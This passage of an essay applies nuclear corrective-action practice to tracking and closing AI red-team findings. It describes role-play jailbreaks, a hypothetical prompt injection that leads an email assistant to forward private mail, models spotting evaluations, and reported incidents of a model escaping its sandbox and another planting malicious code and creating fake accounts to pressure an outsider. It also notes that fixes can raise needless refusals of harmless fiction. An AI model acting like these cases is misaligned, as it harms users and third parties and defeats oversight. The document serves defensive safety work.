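The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the retests can't show that. Even a 1 percent success rate per attempt may be too high. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100), and one persistent user could make that many in an afternoon.

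The number of retests should also depend on how often the original attack worked. If the play got the recipe five times out of six and the fix did nothing, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be one in 60 million. If it worked one time in a hundred, 100 retests in a row would come back clean 37 percent of the time even without a fix. Testers therefore need to measure the failure rate before and after the fix, using the same rules for grading answers. They also have to choose the number of retests in advance, as drug makers do.

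Rare failures take many tests to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a harm occurs once in 10,000 answers, it takes nearly 30,000 clean retests to cut the chance of missing it to 5 percent. Kaur argues that for some still rarer harms, developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### When attempts are not independent

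All these figures hold only if each retest adds new information, and many retests don't. If testers run each of 30 rewordings 10 times, they get 300 results, but repeats of the same wording tend to agree. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as an approximation, divides the number of retests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per wording and ρ measures how closely they agree, from 0 to 1. With 10 repeats and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 retests count as about 158 independent retests, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. If the repeats always agree, they count as only 30, and the bound is 9.5 percent.

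*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on workplace tasks with a target that was easiest to reach by breaking the rules. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. The runs were not independent, because they were two versions each of 40 scenarios, so the researchers calculated the upper bound on the violation rate from 40 scenarios and got 8.81 percent. The same formula would have given 4.5 percent for 80 independent runs.

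Dependence also changes the attacker's chances. A failure rate of 1 percent could mean that every wording works one time in a hundred, or that one wording in a hundred works every time. In the second case, a user who sends one randomly chosen wording 100 times has only a 1 percent chance of getting the recipe. A user who tries 100 different wordings still has a 63 percent chance, and can then post the successful wording for others to use.

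A user who learns from each refusal may do even better. When a tester works this way, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the previous answer.

That single trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptably safe one 10 percent of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much if the unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe one half as often.

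To estimate the 90 percent, testers need a model they know has the weakness. A developer checking a fix already has one, the model from before the fix. If the campaign can't break that model either, failing to break the new one is very little evidence that the fix worked.

### Prompts the fixers have not seen

In the toxic gas case, the developer retested the model on the same prompts it had just trained the model on. A better retest uses new variants of those prompts that someone else writes and keeps from the people making the fix. Some might only reword the play, while others might turn it into a film script or a villain's diary.

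AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can handle a situation safely but act unsafely when it changes slightly. *AURA-Eval* (2026) took scenarios that agents had handled safely and changed one feature at a time. The agents acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases when the change removed human oversight, and in 14 of 78 when it increased the scale of the possible harm. These changes went further than rewording a prompt, so a fix to a chat model might hold up better against new wordings.

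If the model fails some of the unseen variants and the developer adds those to the training data, the next retest needs a fresh set. Passing is also limited evidence that a fix worked, because research from 2025 and 2026, including *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), generally finds that defences which pass a fixed set of tests still fail against attackers who adapt and keep trying.

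### Damage to other behaviour

The fixed model may now refuse harmless crime fiction. To find out, testers can give the old and new models the same 1,000 ordinary requests for crime stories. If refusals rise from 20 to 60, the developer has a new finding. The developer should decide before the test how large a rise it will tolerate, because after weeks of work on a fix, its staff can be tempted to accept almost any side effect.

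A fix may also cause damage outside the behavior it targets. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a training update for one task may change what a model refuses to do in others. Testers therefore need a broad set of ordinary tasks and old safety tests as well as the crime stories.

Anyone checking a fix should read each result separately, since a better average can hide a decline. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse, but had a few minor regressions. It was also slightly more likely to give discouraging or moralising answers. Those changes came with a new model, so nobody can attribute them to a single fix.

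### Later versions of the model

A closed finding can return when the developer releases its next model. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate rose in four families and fell in five. Only two of the changes were too large to be sampling noise, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3 to 21.2 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40 to 62.8 percent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

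Specific weaknesses can come back too. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) looked for security flaws in code written by models. Integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it, was almost absent from Gemini 2.5 Pro's code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models.

Even a minor update needs a retest. The red-team study of Anthropic's models found that resistance to attack improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that Fable 5.1 lost most of the gain.

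The record of a retest also has to identify the exact model version. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that Google and Anthropic both offer model names that automatically point to newer versions. A record with only such a name may not show which version somebody tested. The same study found that six of nine providers document substantial re-evaluation for major releases. However, a general re-evaluation may not include the prompts from an old finding.

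A developer could keep the retests for every closed finding and run them on each new version. With 1,000 closed findings and 300 retests each, that means 300,000 runs per version. Software can do most of this work, though people would need to check a sample of the grading.

### When the model recognises the test

Every retest relies on the model behaving as it would with real users, but models are quite good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of both and asked them which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

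The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem when it followed up an incident from one of its hacking evaluations. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and it created fake accounts to press that person to accept the code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges that offered a similar temptation.

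| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60 percent | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1 percent | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 percent | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent | Practical obstacles |
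| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent | Harmful or outside the task |

The behaviour nearly disappeared between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and on that measure alone Anthropic could close the finding. But the researchers could not tell whether the later Anthropic models were better behaved or just better at spotting the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the later models did so much more often.

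Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so the model may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet.

The reasons in the table also matter when deciding whether to close a finding. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult. It might behave differently if the attack were easier, and a more capable successor might find it easier.

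Asking the model what it would do can't replace a retest. In a separate experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often continued an attack in situations where it answered, when questioned, that the attack would harm a real person.

Other evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which models' stated suspicions had little effect on their behaviour.

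A model may recognise retests for a single finding especially easily because they resemble one another. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results from one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often shown that it recognised the tests, which were many similar variants of three scenarios.

Testers can build retests from real conversations so that the model is less likely to recognise them as tests, and they can check its reasoning for signs that it suspects one. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so the developer should also track how often the failure occurs in real use after the fix.

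### Four ways to close a finding

A developer could replace the label "fixed" with four closing states, each with its own evidence and its own triggers for reopening.

| Closing state | Evidence it needs | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause removed | A tested explanation of the cause, clean retests on unseen variants, and no serious damage to other behaviour | The same failure, or another with the same cause, in any later version |
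| Blocked by a safeguard | Retests of the whole product, including attempts to get round the safeguard, and a check that it covers every way of reaching the model | A successful way round it, a change to the safeguard, or a new product without it |
| Risk accepted | A measured failure rate, an estimate of the worst likely harm, written reasons and an expiry date | The expiry date, a higher failure rate, or new abilities or users that raise the possible harm |
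| Overtaken by a new model | Confirmation that the old model is out of service, and clean retests on the new one | The old model's return to service, or a failure in the new one |

"Cause removed" should require the most evidence. In the toxic gas case, the developer believes its standard safety data contained too little fiction. It could test this by training two small models, one with added fiction and one without, and giving both the unseen variants. If only the model without the added fiction fails, that supports the explanation, although a large model might still behave differently.

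Many training fixes would probably belong under "blocked by a safeguard", because the developer has taught the model to refuse without finding out why it failed. In nuclear terms, such a fix mitigates a repeat but does not preclude it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that safeguards can become less effective as attackers develop new ways around them. These findings therefore need periodic retests even when the model hasn't changed.

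A finding should be marked "risk accepted" when the developer has decided to leave the failure unfixed, which resembles a nuclear plant's "use-as-is" decision. "Could not reproduce" should not be a separate state. If a failure occurs once in 100 attempts, there is an 82 percent chance that 20 attempts will not reproduce it. A finding that testers could not reproduce should stay open for more testing unless somebody accepts the risk in writing.

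Releasing a new model is not evidence that an old finding was fixed, as the return of the toxic gas prompt after five months showed. Developers may still be most tempted to close findings as "overtaken by a new model", because they release models often and each release seems to make the old list obsolete. They also can't use this state for a model that anyone can download, since they can't take every copy out of service.

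A finding may pass through more than one state. The developer could block the toxic gas prompt within a day, record the finding as "blocked by a safeguard", and move it to "cause removed" only after the next model, trained on the corrected data, passed the retests.

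## Which features could transfer to AI test findings, and what would have to change?

Most of a corrective action program could transfer to AI testing, because most of it is keeping records and assigning people to decisions. Of the eight features below, the two with the clearest case are having someone other than the fixer close a finding and looking for repeats. Davis-Besse failed at both, and a developer could start either without a new law or a theory of why its model misbehaves.

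In the table's last column, "published" means that someone has proposed the feature for AI. "Inference" means that it follows from how the older industries work, but nobody appears to have proposed it for AI test findings.

| Feature | Judgment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One register open to all staff and outside testers | Adopt, with the dangerous details locked | Published for tracking and for outside reports; the single shared register is an inference |
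| Duties that rise with severity | Adopt, with public criteria | Published for grading; the duties at each grade are an inference |
| A decision on whether the model may stay in use | Adopt for serious findings | OpenAI has done this for an internal model; a written decision for each finding is an inference |
| A search for the same flaw in sibling models | Adopt for serious findings | Inference |
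| Closure by someone other than the fixer | Adopt first | Published for audits of whole companies; applying it to single findings is an inference |
| A delayed effectiveness review | Adopt, tied to releases and not the calendar | Published in outline |
| Trending of repeats | Adopt first | Inference, though existing tools record much of the data |
| Sharing between companies | Adopt, but one company can't do it alone | Published |

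The closest published parallel to the whole scheme is from Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, which recommends following a root cause analysis with technical controls, process changes and stronger governance. However, its recommendations are for AI failures in physical settings such as robotics and aviation.

### One finding from report to review

A hypothetical finding can show how the features work together. A developer sells an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. An attacker can hide instructions in the material it reads, a method called prompt injection.

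| Date | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| May 4, 10:20 | Outside tester | A hidden line in a PDF attachment told the assistant to forward the user's last five emails to a stranger. It did so in 12 of 40 attempts. Files and exact model version attached. |
| May 4, 13:05 | Safety lead on call | Assistant stays in service, but must now ask the user before sending anything to a new address. Renew or withdraw this decision by June 22. |
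| May 5 | Screening group | Breaks our rule that the assistant takes orders only from its user. Serious: private email could leak, and the method is easy to copy. Cause due May 26. Codes: hidden instruction, attachment, private data. |
| May 6 | Disclosure lead | Sent a description of the method to other developers, who agreed not to publish before June 22. |
| May 8 | Testing team | Small model fails 31 of 100 attempts. Coding model fails none of 100 with PDFs, but 9 of 100 with the same line in a code comment. |
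| May 22 | Training team | Our training examples of hidden instructions were all web pages. A test model trained without attachments and code comments failed 83 of 300 attempts. One trained with them failed 2. |
| June 12 | Training team | Added attachments and code comments to the standard training data. Retrained all three models. |
| June 19 | Tester from another group | Turned off the confirmation step and tried 300 new files on each model, once each. No failures. Refusals of honest forwarding requests went from 11 to 13 in 1,000. Close as "cause removed". Keep the confirmation step until the review. |
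| June 22 | Disclosure lead | Told the outside tester the result. Tester may publish. |
| September 24 | Second tester, on the next major model | No failures in 300 new attachments and code files. Fails 14 of 100 attempts with voicemail transcripts, which the product began to read in August. Not effective. Reopen. |

The explanation in May was true but too narrow. The training data lacked attachments because nobody was responsible for adding examples when the product began to read a new kind of material. The same thing happened with voicemail in August, so the second fix should change the checklist for launching features. In June, 300 clean retests per model could not have exposed this gap, because the voicemail feature did not exist yet.

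### One register for everyone

In a register, Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to xAI would have had a number, an owner and a status, so anyone checking for late items would have found it.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls for organisations to track and rank the issues that red-teaming finds, fix them, and verify that the fixes create no new problems. Otherwise, it argues, red-teaming is only a "performative exercise". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) uses ordinary computer security as its model. In that field, the red team must demonstrate a weakness and argue fairly for how much it matters, while the host organisation works with the team on a fix and keeps the team informed. AI red teams often have no such arrangement.

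A nuclear plant can let nearly everyone read a report about a slow valve, but a register of AI findings would contain working attacks that a thief could use. The developer could therefore divide each entry in two. All staff would see the model, the type of failure, the owner and the status, but only people working on the finding could open the prompts and answers. Outside testers would see the status of their own reports.

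Developers already know how to restrict access in this way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes isolated rooms for reading sensitive material, tiers of access, and sessions with limits on time and volume. It cites OpenAI, which gave the evaluator Apollo Research limited access of this kind to two models' private reasoning. However, an engineer who can't read a prompt may not recognise a problem that already came up last month.

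The register would also add to the legal risk of writing findings down. Test logs and emails would exist anyway, and the register might show that the company acted quickly, but this only partly answers the concern. A developer that volunteers to keep a thorough register still takes a risk that a careless competitor avoids, whereas the law holds all nuclear plants to the same requirements.

### Duties that rise with severity

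If findings aren't graded by seriousness, a developer will either investigate trivial ones too thoroughly or give serious ones the same quick patch as the rest. Two grades might be enough at first, although the rebuilt program at the NIST reactor has four. For an ordinary finding, staff would repair the fault, assign it a code and close it without looking for a cause. A serious finding would need every step in the email record.

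Software can assign a finding's first grade. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that turns automated attacks into findings and gives each finding one of five grades, based on how fully the model complied and the kind of harm the attacker requested. This is fast and consistent, but a single conversation can't show whether other models have the same flaw or how easily it could recur. The Nuclear Energy Institute's screening criteria include both. People should therefore be free to raise the software's grade as they learn more, but should have to give a written reason for lowering it.

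Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria for grading outsiders' reports in enough detail for an expert to apply them. They would also let a tester appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leaders would have to sign off on any decision to override that expert, and the override would be counted in published statistics.

Findings can be hard to grade because a model has no full specification to deviate from. The email example avoids this problem because the company had a written rule that the assistant takes orders only from its user. An answer in which a character in a play warns against mixing two cleaning products is harder to judge. If two competent testers disagree about whether an answer is a failure, they have found a gap in the policy. They can log the gap as the finding, and the corrective action is to write the missing rule and add the case to the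 graders' examples. The specification would still be incomplete, but the developer would have a growing set of decided cases.

Developers also still have much to document about their own processes. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 percent. Some of those criteria may not suit AI, but the nature of language models alone is unlikely to explain a score that low.

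### May the model stay in use?

The safety lead in the email example made this decision less than three hours after the report, long before anyone knew the cause. Without such a step, a model stays in service while people work on the fix, even though nobody has decided that it should.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees tried out a model built for very long tasks, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. The model was told to post some results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted them publicly on GitHub.

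OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI restored limited access after judging the missed ones to be low in severity. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

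This is close to what a nuclear plant does with a faulty valve. But the evidence for restarting was weaker, because the company graded the misses itself and a model does not always attempt the same thing when replayed.

The pause also caused fairly little disruption, since only employees lost access. Withdrawing a model that millions of customers depend on could do more harm than the flaw, and the previous version may be worse. But developers usually have options between full service and none. They can switch off one tool, require confirmation, limit a feature to known customers or watch for the attack while engineers work. Even a decision to change nothing should be recorded with the name of the person responsible, the reason and an expiry date. OpenAI already documents why it considers a model's overall risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no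 longer hold. Developers could do the same for single findings.

### The same flaw in sibling models

This is probably the easiest feature to adopt, because a tester can try the same files on two other models in an afternoon, while mechanics need access to 22 valves to time them.

The developer first has to decide which models count as siblings. A useful definition would cover any model, including those still in training, that shares training data, a base model or a safeguard with the one that failed. Testers also need to vary the attack. In the email example, the coding model ignored every PDF but obeyed the same line in a code comment, so a tester who tried only the PDFs would have cleared it.

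A developer with dozens of models and thousands of findings can't do this for every entry. It could reserve the full search for serious findings and run the original prompts automatically for the rest. That would miss some siblings, but the developer might still notice them through the trend codes.

### Who should close a finding?

The people who fixed a model want their fix to have worked, and they usually have a release date to meet. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teams, found that findings that cast doubt on a system's basic design are seen as destabilising because they require extensive rework and may delay the product. One interviewee described a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Someone who closes a finding under this pressure is not necessarily dishonest. In the toxic gas case, the developer retested with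 the same prompts it had used in training and probably believed the result.

Someone else should therefore make the decision, but few people have both the skill to judge a fix and enough distance from it.

| Who could close the finding | Skill | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who made the fix | Knows it best | None |
| A tester from another group in the company | High | Some, but has the same employer and often the same release date |
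| Internal audit | Good at checking records, often weak on AI models | Reports to the board |
| An outside evaluator under contract | High, but knows less about the company's systems | Separate employer, but the developer usually pays |
| A government institute | High | No commercial interest in the release, but few staff for routine closures |

Internal audit looks like the obvious choice. In the three lines of defence model, the people who build and run a product are the first line, risk specialists are the second, and internal audit is the third. Internal audit checks the other two and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests that auditors could bring in their own red team to see whether the first two lines had found all the relevant risks. It also notes that medium-sized AI labs usually had no internal audit team.

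Schuett made the fuller case for such a team in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He also warned that the team adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its benefits depend on individual auditors' ability to spot bad practice. The last warning matters a lot here because an auditor can confirm that someone ran 300 retests without noticing that they were all rewordings of the training examples.

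Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the function:

- An in-house team knows the company, can follow fixes over time and keeps secrets inside, but outsiders may see it as marking its own homework.
- An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but the developer has to share more sensitive material with people who know its systems less well.
- In a mixed team, a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists for particular jobs.

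They find the mixed team most flexible, though it needs more coordination. They also want a cooling-off period, so that engineers who move into audit do not review controls they recently helped design.

By the same logic, internal auditors should not close findings themselves. If they sign off every serious fix, nobody inside the company is left to check those decisions independently. Drug makers and nuclear plants separate the two jobs, and an AI developer could do the same:

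1. A tester from outside the group that made the fix decides whether to close each serious finding, using prompts that the fixers have not seen. The tester's pay and promotion should not depend on the release.
2. Internal auditors, with outside specialists, check a sample of those decisions and report to the board.
3. An outside auditor checks another sample and publishes a conclusion.

The division of labour is an inference, but the last step draws on a detailed proposal. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) do not consider internal audit alone independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. They want outside auditors to examine a company's practices as a whole, at one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence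 and can detect cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice. The two highest levels were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared.

The proposal also shows how scarce independent auditors are. Many experts hold shares in AI companies, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning a direct stake in the company they audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical jobs on the audit. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees can threaten the firm's independence. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist firm might struggle to stay below that share. Auditors who depend on repeat business may also go easy on a client, so the proposal calls for research into other ways to pay them.

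Cost is the practical objection. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second. That is too much to pay to close one prompt injection finding, but an auditor can check a sample of closures. If a company closed 1,000 findings last year and the auditor draws 60 at random and finds every closure sound, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of the closures were unsound. The auditor could also select worrying closures, as NRC inspectors do, but should leave them out of that estimate.

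An auditor can rerun a test more easily on an AI model than at a nuclear plant. A nuclear inspector would need the plant's help to time a valve, but an AI auditor with access to the model can try 300 new files overnight. The developer must not learn from these files, and Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent.

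None of this supplies an inspector with the power to enforce a decision. If the product director can overrule the tester, the tester's independence may matter little. A company can at least require that anyone who overrules a closure decision does so in writing and that the board sees it. Boards do sometimes act. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, that the committee twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. Outside auditors can also treat an unjustified refusal to show them something as a bad sign and report it, as financial auditors do. These measures make it embarrassing for a company to ignore a bad closure, but they don't prevent it.

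### A review after the next release

Nuclear engineers can check a fix by measuring the same spring a year later. An AI model may be gone by then, because major releases come roughly 110 days apart, according to Gomez and colleagues. Reviewing a fix to a model that no longer exists might seem pointless.

But the review is about the cause, which can remain after the model is gone. Both the training data gap in the toxic gas case and the missing step in the email developer's launch checklist did. The review date should therefore depend on events. A review could be due at the next major release, or sooner if the product gains a new tool or begins to read a new kind of file. Brundage and colleagues similarly say that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

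*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) also gives a legal reason for such reviews. It argues that to meet the EU AI Act's expectations, developers will need to prove that findings led to fixes and that they retested those fixes in later releases.

Frequent releases could create more reviews than a testing team can handle. Software can rerun the old prompts for ordinary findings so that people can write new attacks for the serious ones. If the team still can't keep up, the developer should grade fewer findings as serious or hire more testers rather than let reviews lapse, because without reviews "cause removed" would mean no more than "fixed".

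### Finding repeats

A developer that closes each finding separately may never notice that it keeps making the same mistake. Trending would reveal this, but a raw count of AI findings is almost meaningless because it depends mostly on the amount of testing. An automated tool can make more attempts in a night than a red team makes in a year.

The invented figures below compare a developer's spring and autumn models.

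| Attack method | Spring: successes in attempts | Per 1,000 | Autumn: successes in attempts | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 300 in 15,000 | 20 | 400 in 80,000 | 5 |
| Hidden instructions | 10 in 5,000 | 2 | 80 in 10,000 | 8 |
| Both | 310 in 20,000 | 15.5 | 480 in 90,000 | 5.3 |

The model became much better at resisting role-play but four times as vulnerable to hidden instructions. Only the separate rates show this, since the raw total rose by more than half while the combined rate fell by two-thirds. At the spring rate, 10,000 attempts with hidden instructions would have produced about 20 successes, and a control chart would have put the upper limit at 20 + 3√20, or about 33. The actual count of 80 is far above that, although the limit should be higher if many of the attempts were rewordings of one another.

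So the developer needs both a measure of effort and a stable way to group findings. Neither is simple.

The number of attempts is a reasonable measure of effort for automated attacks, but hours are better for human testers, and the developer should keep the two measures separate. A stronger attack tool will raise the success rate even if the model is no worse. When the tool changes, testers can run the old and new versions on the same model once to measure the difference.

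Dividing by effort does not work for the number of *distinct* weaknesses, because testers soon begin to find the same ones again. Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses, and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting any particular one. The expected number found after n attempts is:

20 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The number of distinct weaknesses found is 12.6 after 1,000 attempts and almost exactly 20 after 10,000. The number found per 1,000 attempts therefore falls from 12.6 to 2, although the model has not changed. Analysts should compare counts of distinct weaknesses only between campaigns of the same size.

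Grouping related findings matters just as much. The PDF, the code comment and the voicemail transcript in the email example seem unrelated if compared by wording, but coding all three as "hidden instruction" shows that they are one problem that has come back twice. A developer could give every finding four codes: the harm, the method of attack, what the model was reading or doing, and the safeguard that failed. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* already stores each finding's attack strategy and severity, along with tags from security lists kept by bodies such as OWASP and NIST. Outside lists get revised, as the nuclear industry's codes were in 2019, so the developer should keep the original conversations to be able to recode old findings.

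Grouping also keeps machine-generated findings to a manageable number. OpenAI did something similar when an unreleased model wrote jailbreak-like instructions into its own notes. Fried and Sabin report that the company identified 27 affected summaries and disclosed them as one incident. Software that groups findings by similar wording can merge problems with different causes, so people still need to read a few examples from each group.

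Trending could transfer to AI test findings if developers chart the findings across models. Charting a single model would be of little use, because a chart needs a baseline and each release starts a new one. But the same company prepares the training data, writes the policies and decides what to test for every release, so a chart across models can show whether that work is improving.

A harder problem is that people may learn to record less, which will soon happen if managers judge the training team by its number of findings. Automated testing offers a partial check because the software logs every attempt, whatever the result. If human reports fall by half while the automated success rate stays level, someone should ask the testers why. A developer could also look for teams that report nothing, as NRC inspectors do. Not basing bonuses on the number of findings would also help.

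When the chart shows a rise, the developer should open a new finding for the trend itself, with a grade and an owner. Otherwise the analyst will present the chart at a meeting and no one will act on it.

### Sharing between companies

A method that works on one company's model may work on others, so each developer could learn from its competitors' findings. In the email example, other developers heard about the method two days after the report.

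Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports of flaws all year, grade them on a common scale and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. The companies would have a limited time to fix a flaw before the tester could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics for each model, including how long fixes took.

The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

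Sharing a working jailbreak widely before anyone has a fix could help attackers. Software companies face the same risk with vulnerabilities, but their customers can fix the problem by installing a patch, while a jailbreak may still work after several attempted fixes. The clearinghouse could therefore send a description of the method first and release full prompts only to companies that need them for testing. This would sometimes slow the fix, because a description may not be enough to reproduce the attack.

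Companies may also hold back findings that embarrass them. Testers can report these findings themselves if their agreements allow it. Anthropic's open program for finding jailbreaks in Fable 5 explicitly lets researchers report a flaw to other affected companies, and its weapons-related testing program could probably do the same under tighter secrecy.

Sharing findings helps only if the recipients act on them, and nobody at Davis-Besse acted on the report from Oconee. A developer that hears about a flaw in another company's model should open an entry in its own register, name an owner and try the attack on its own models.
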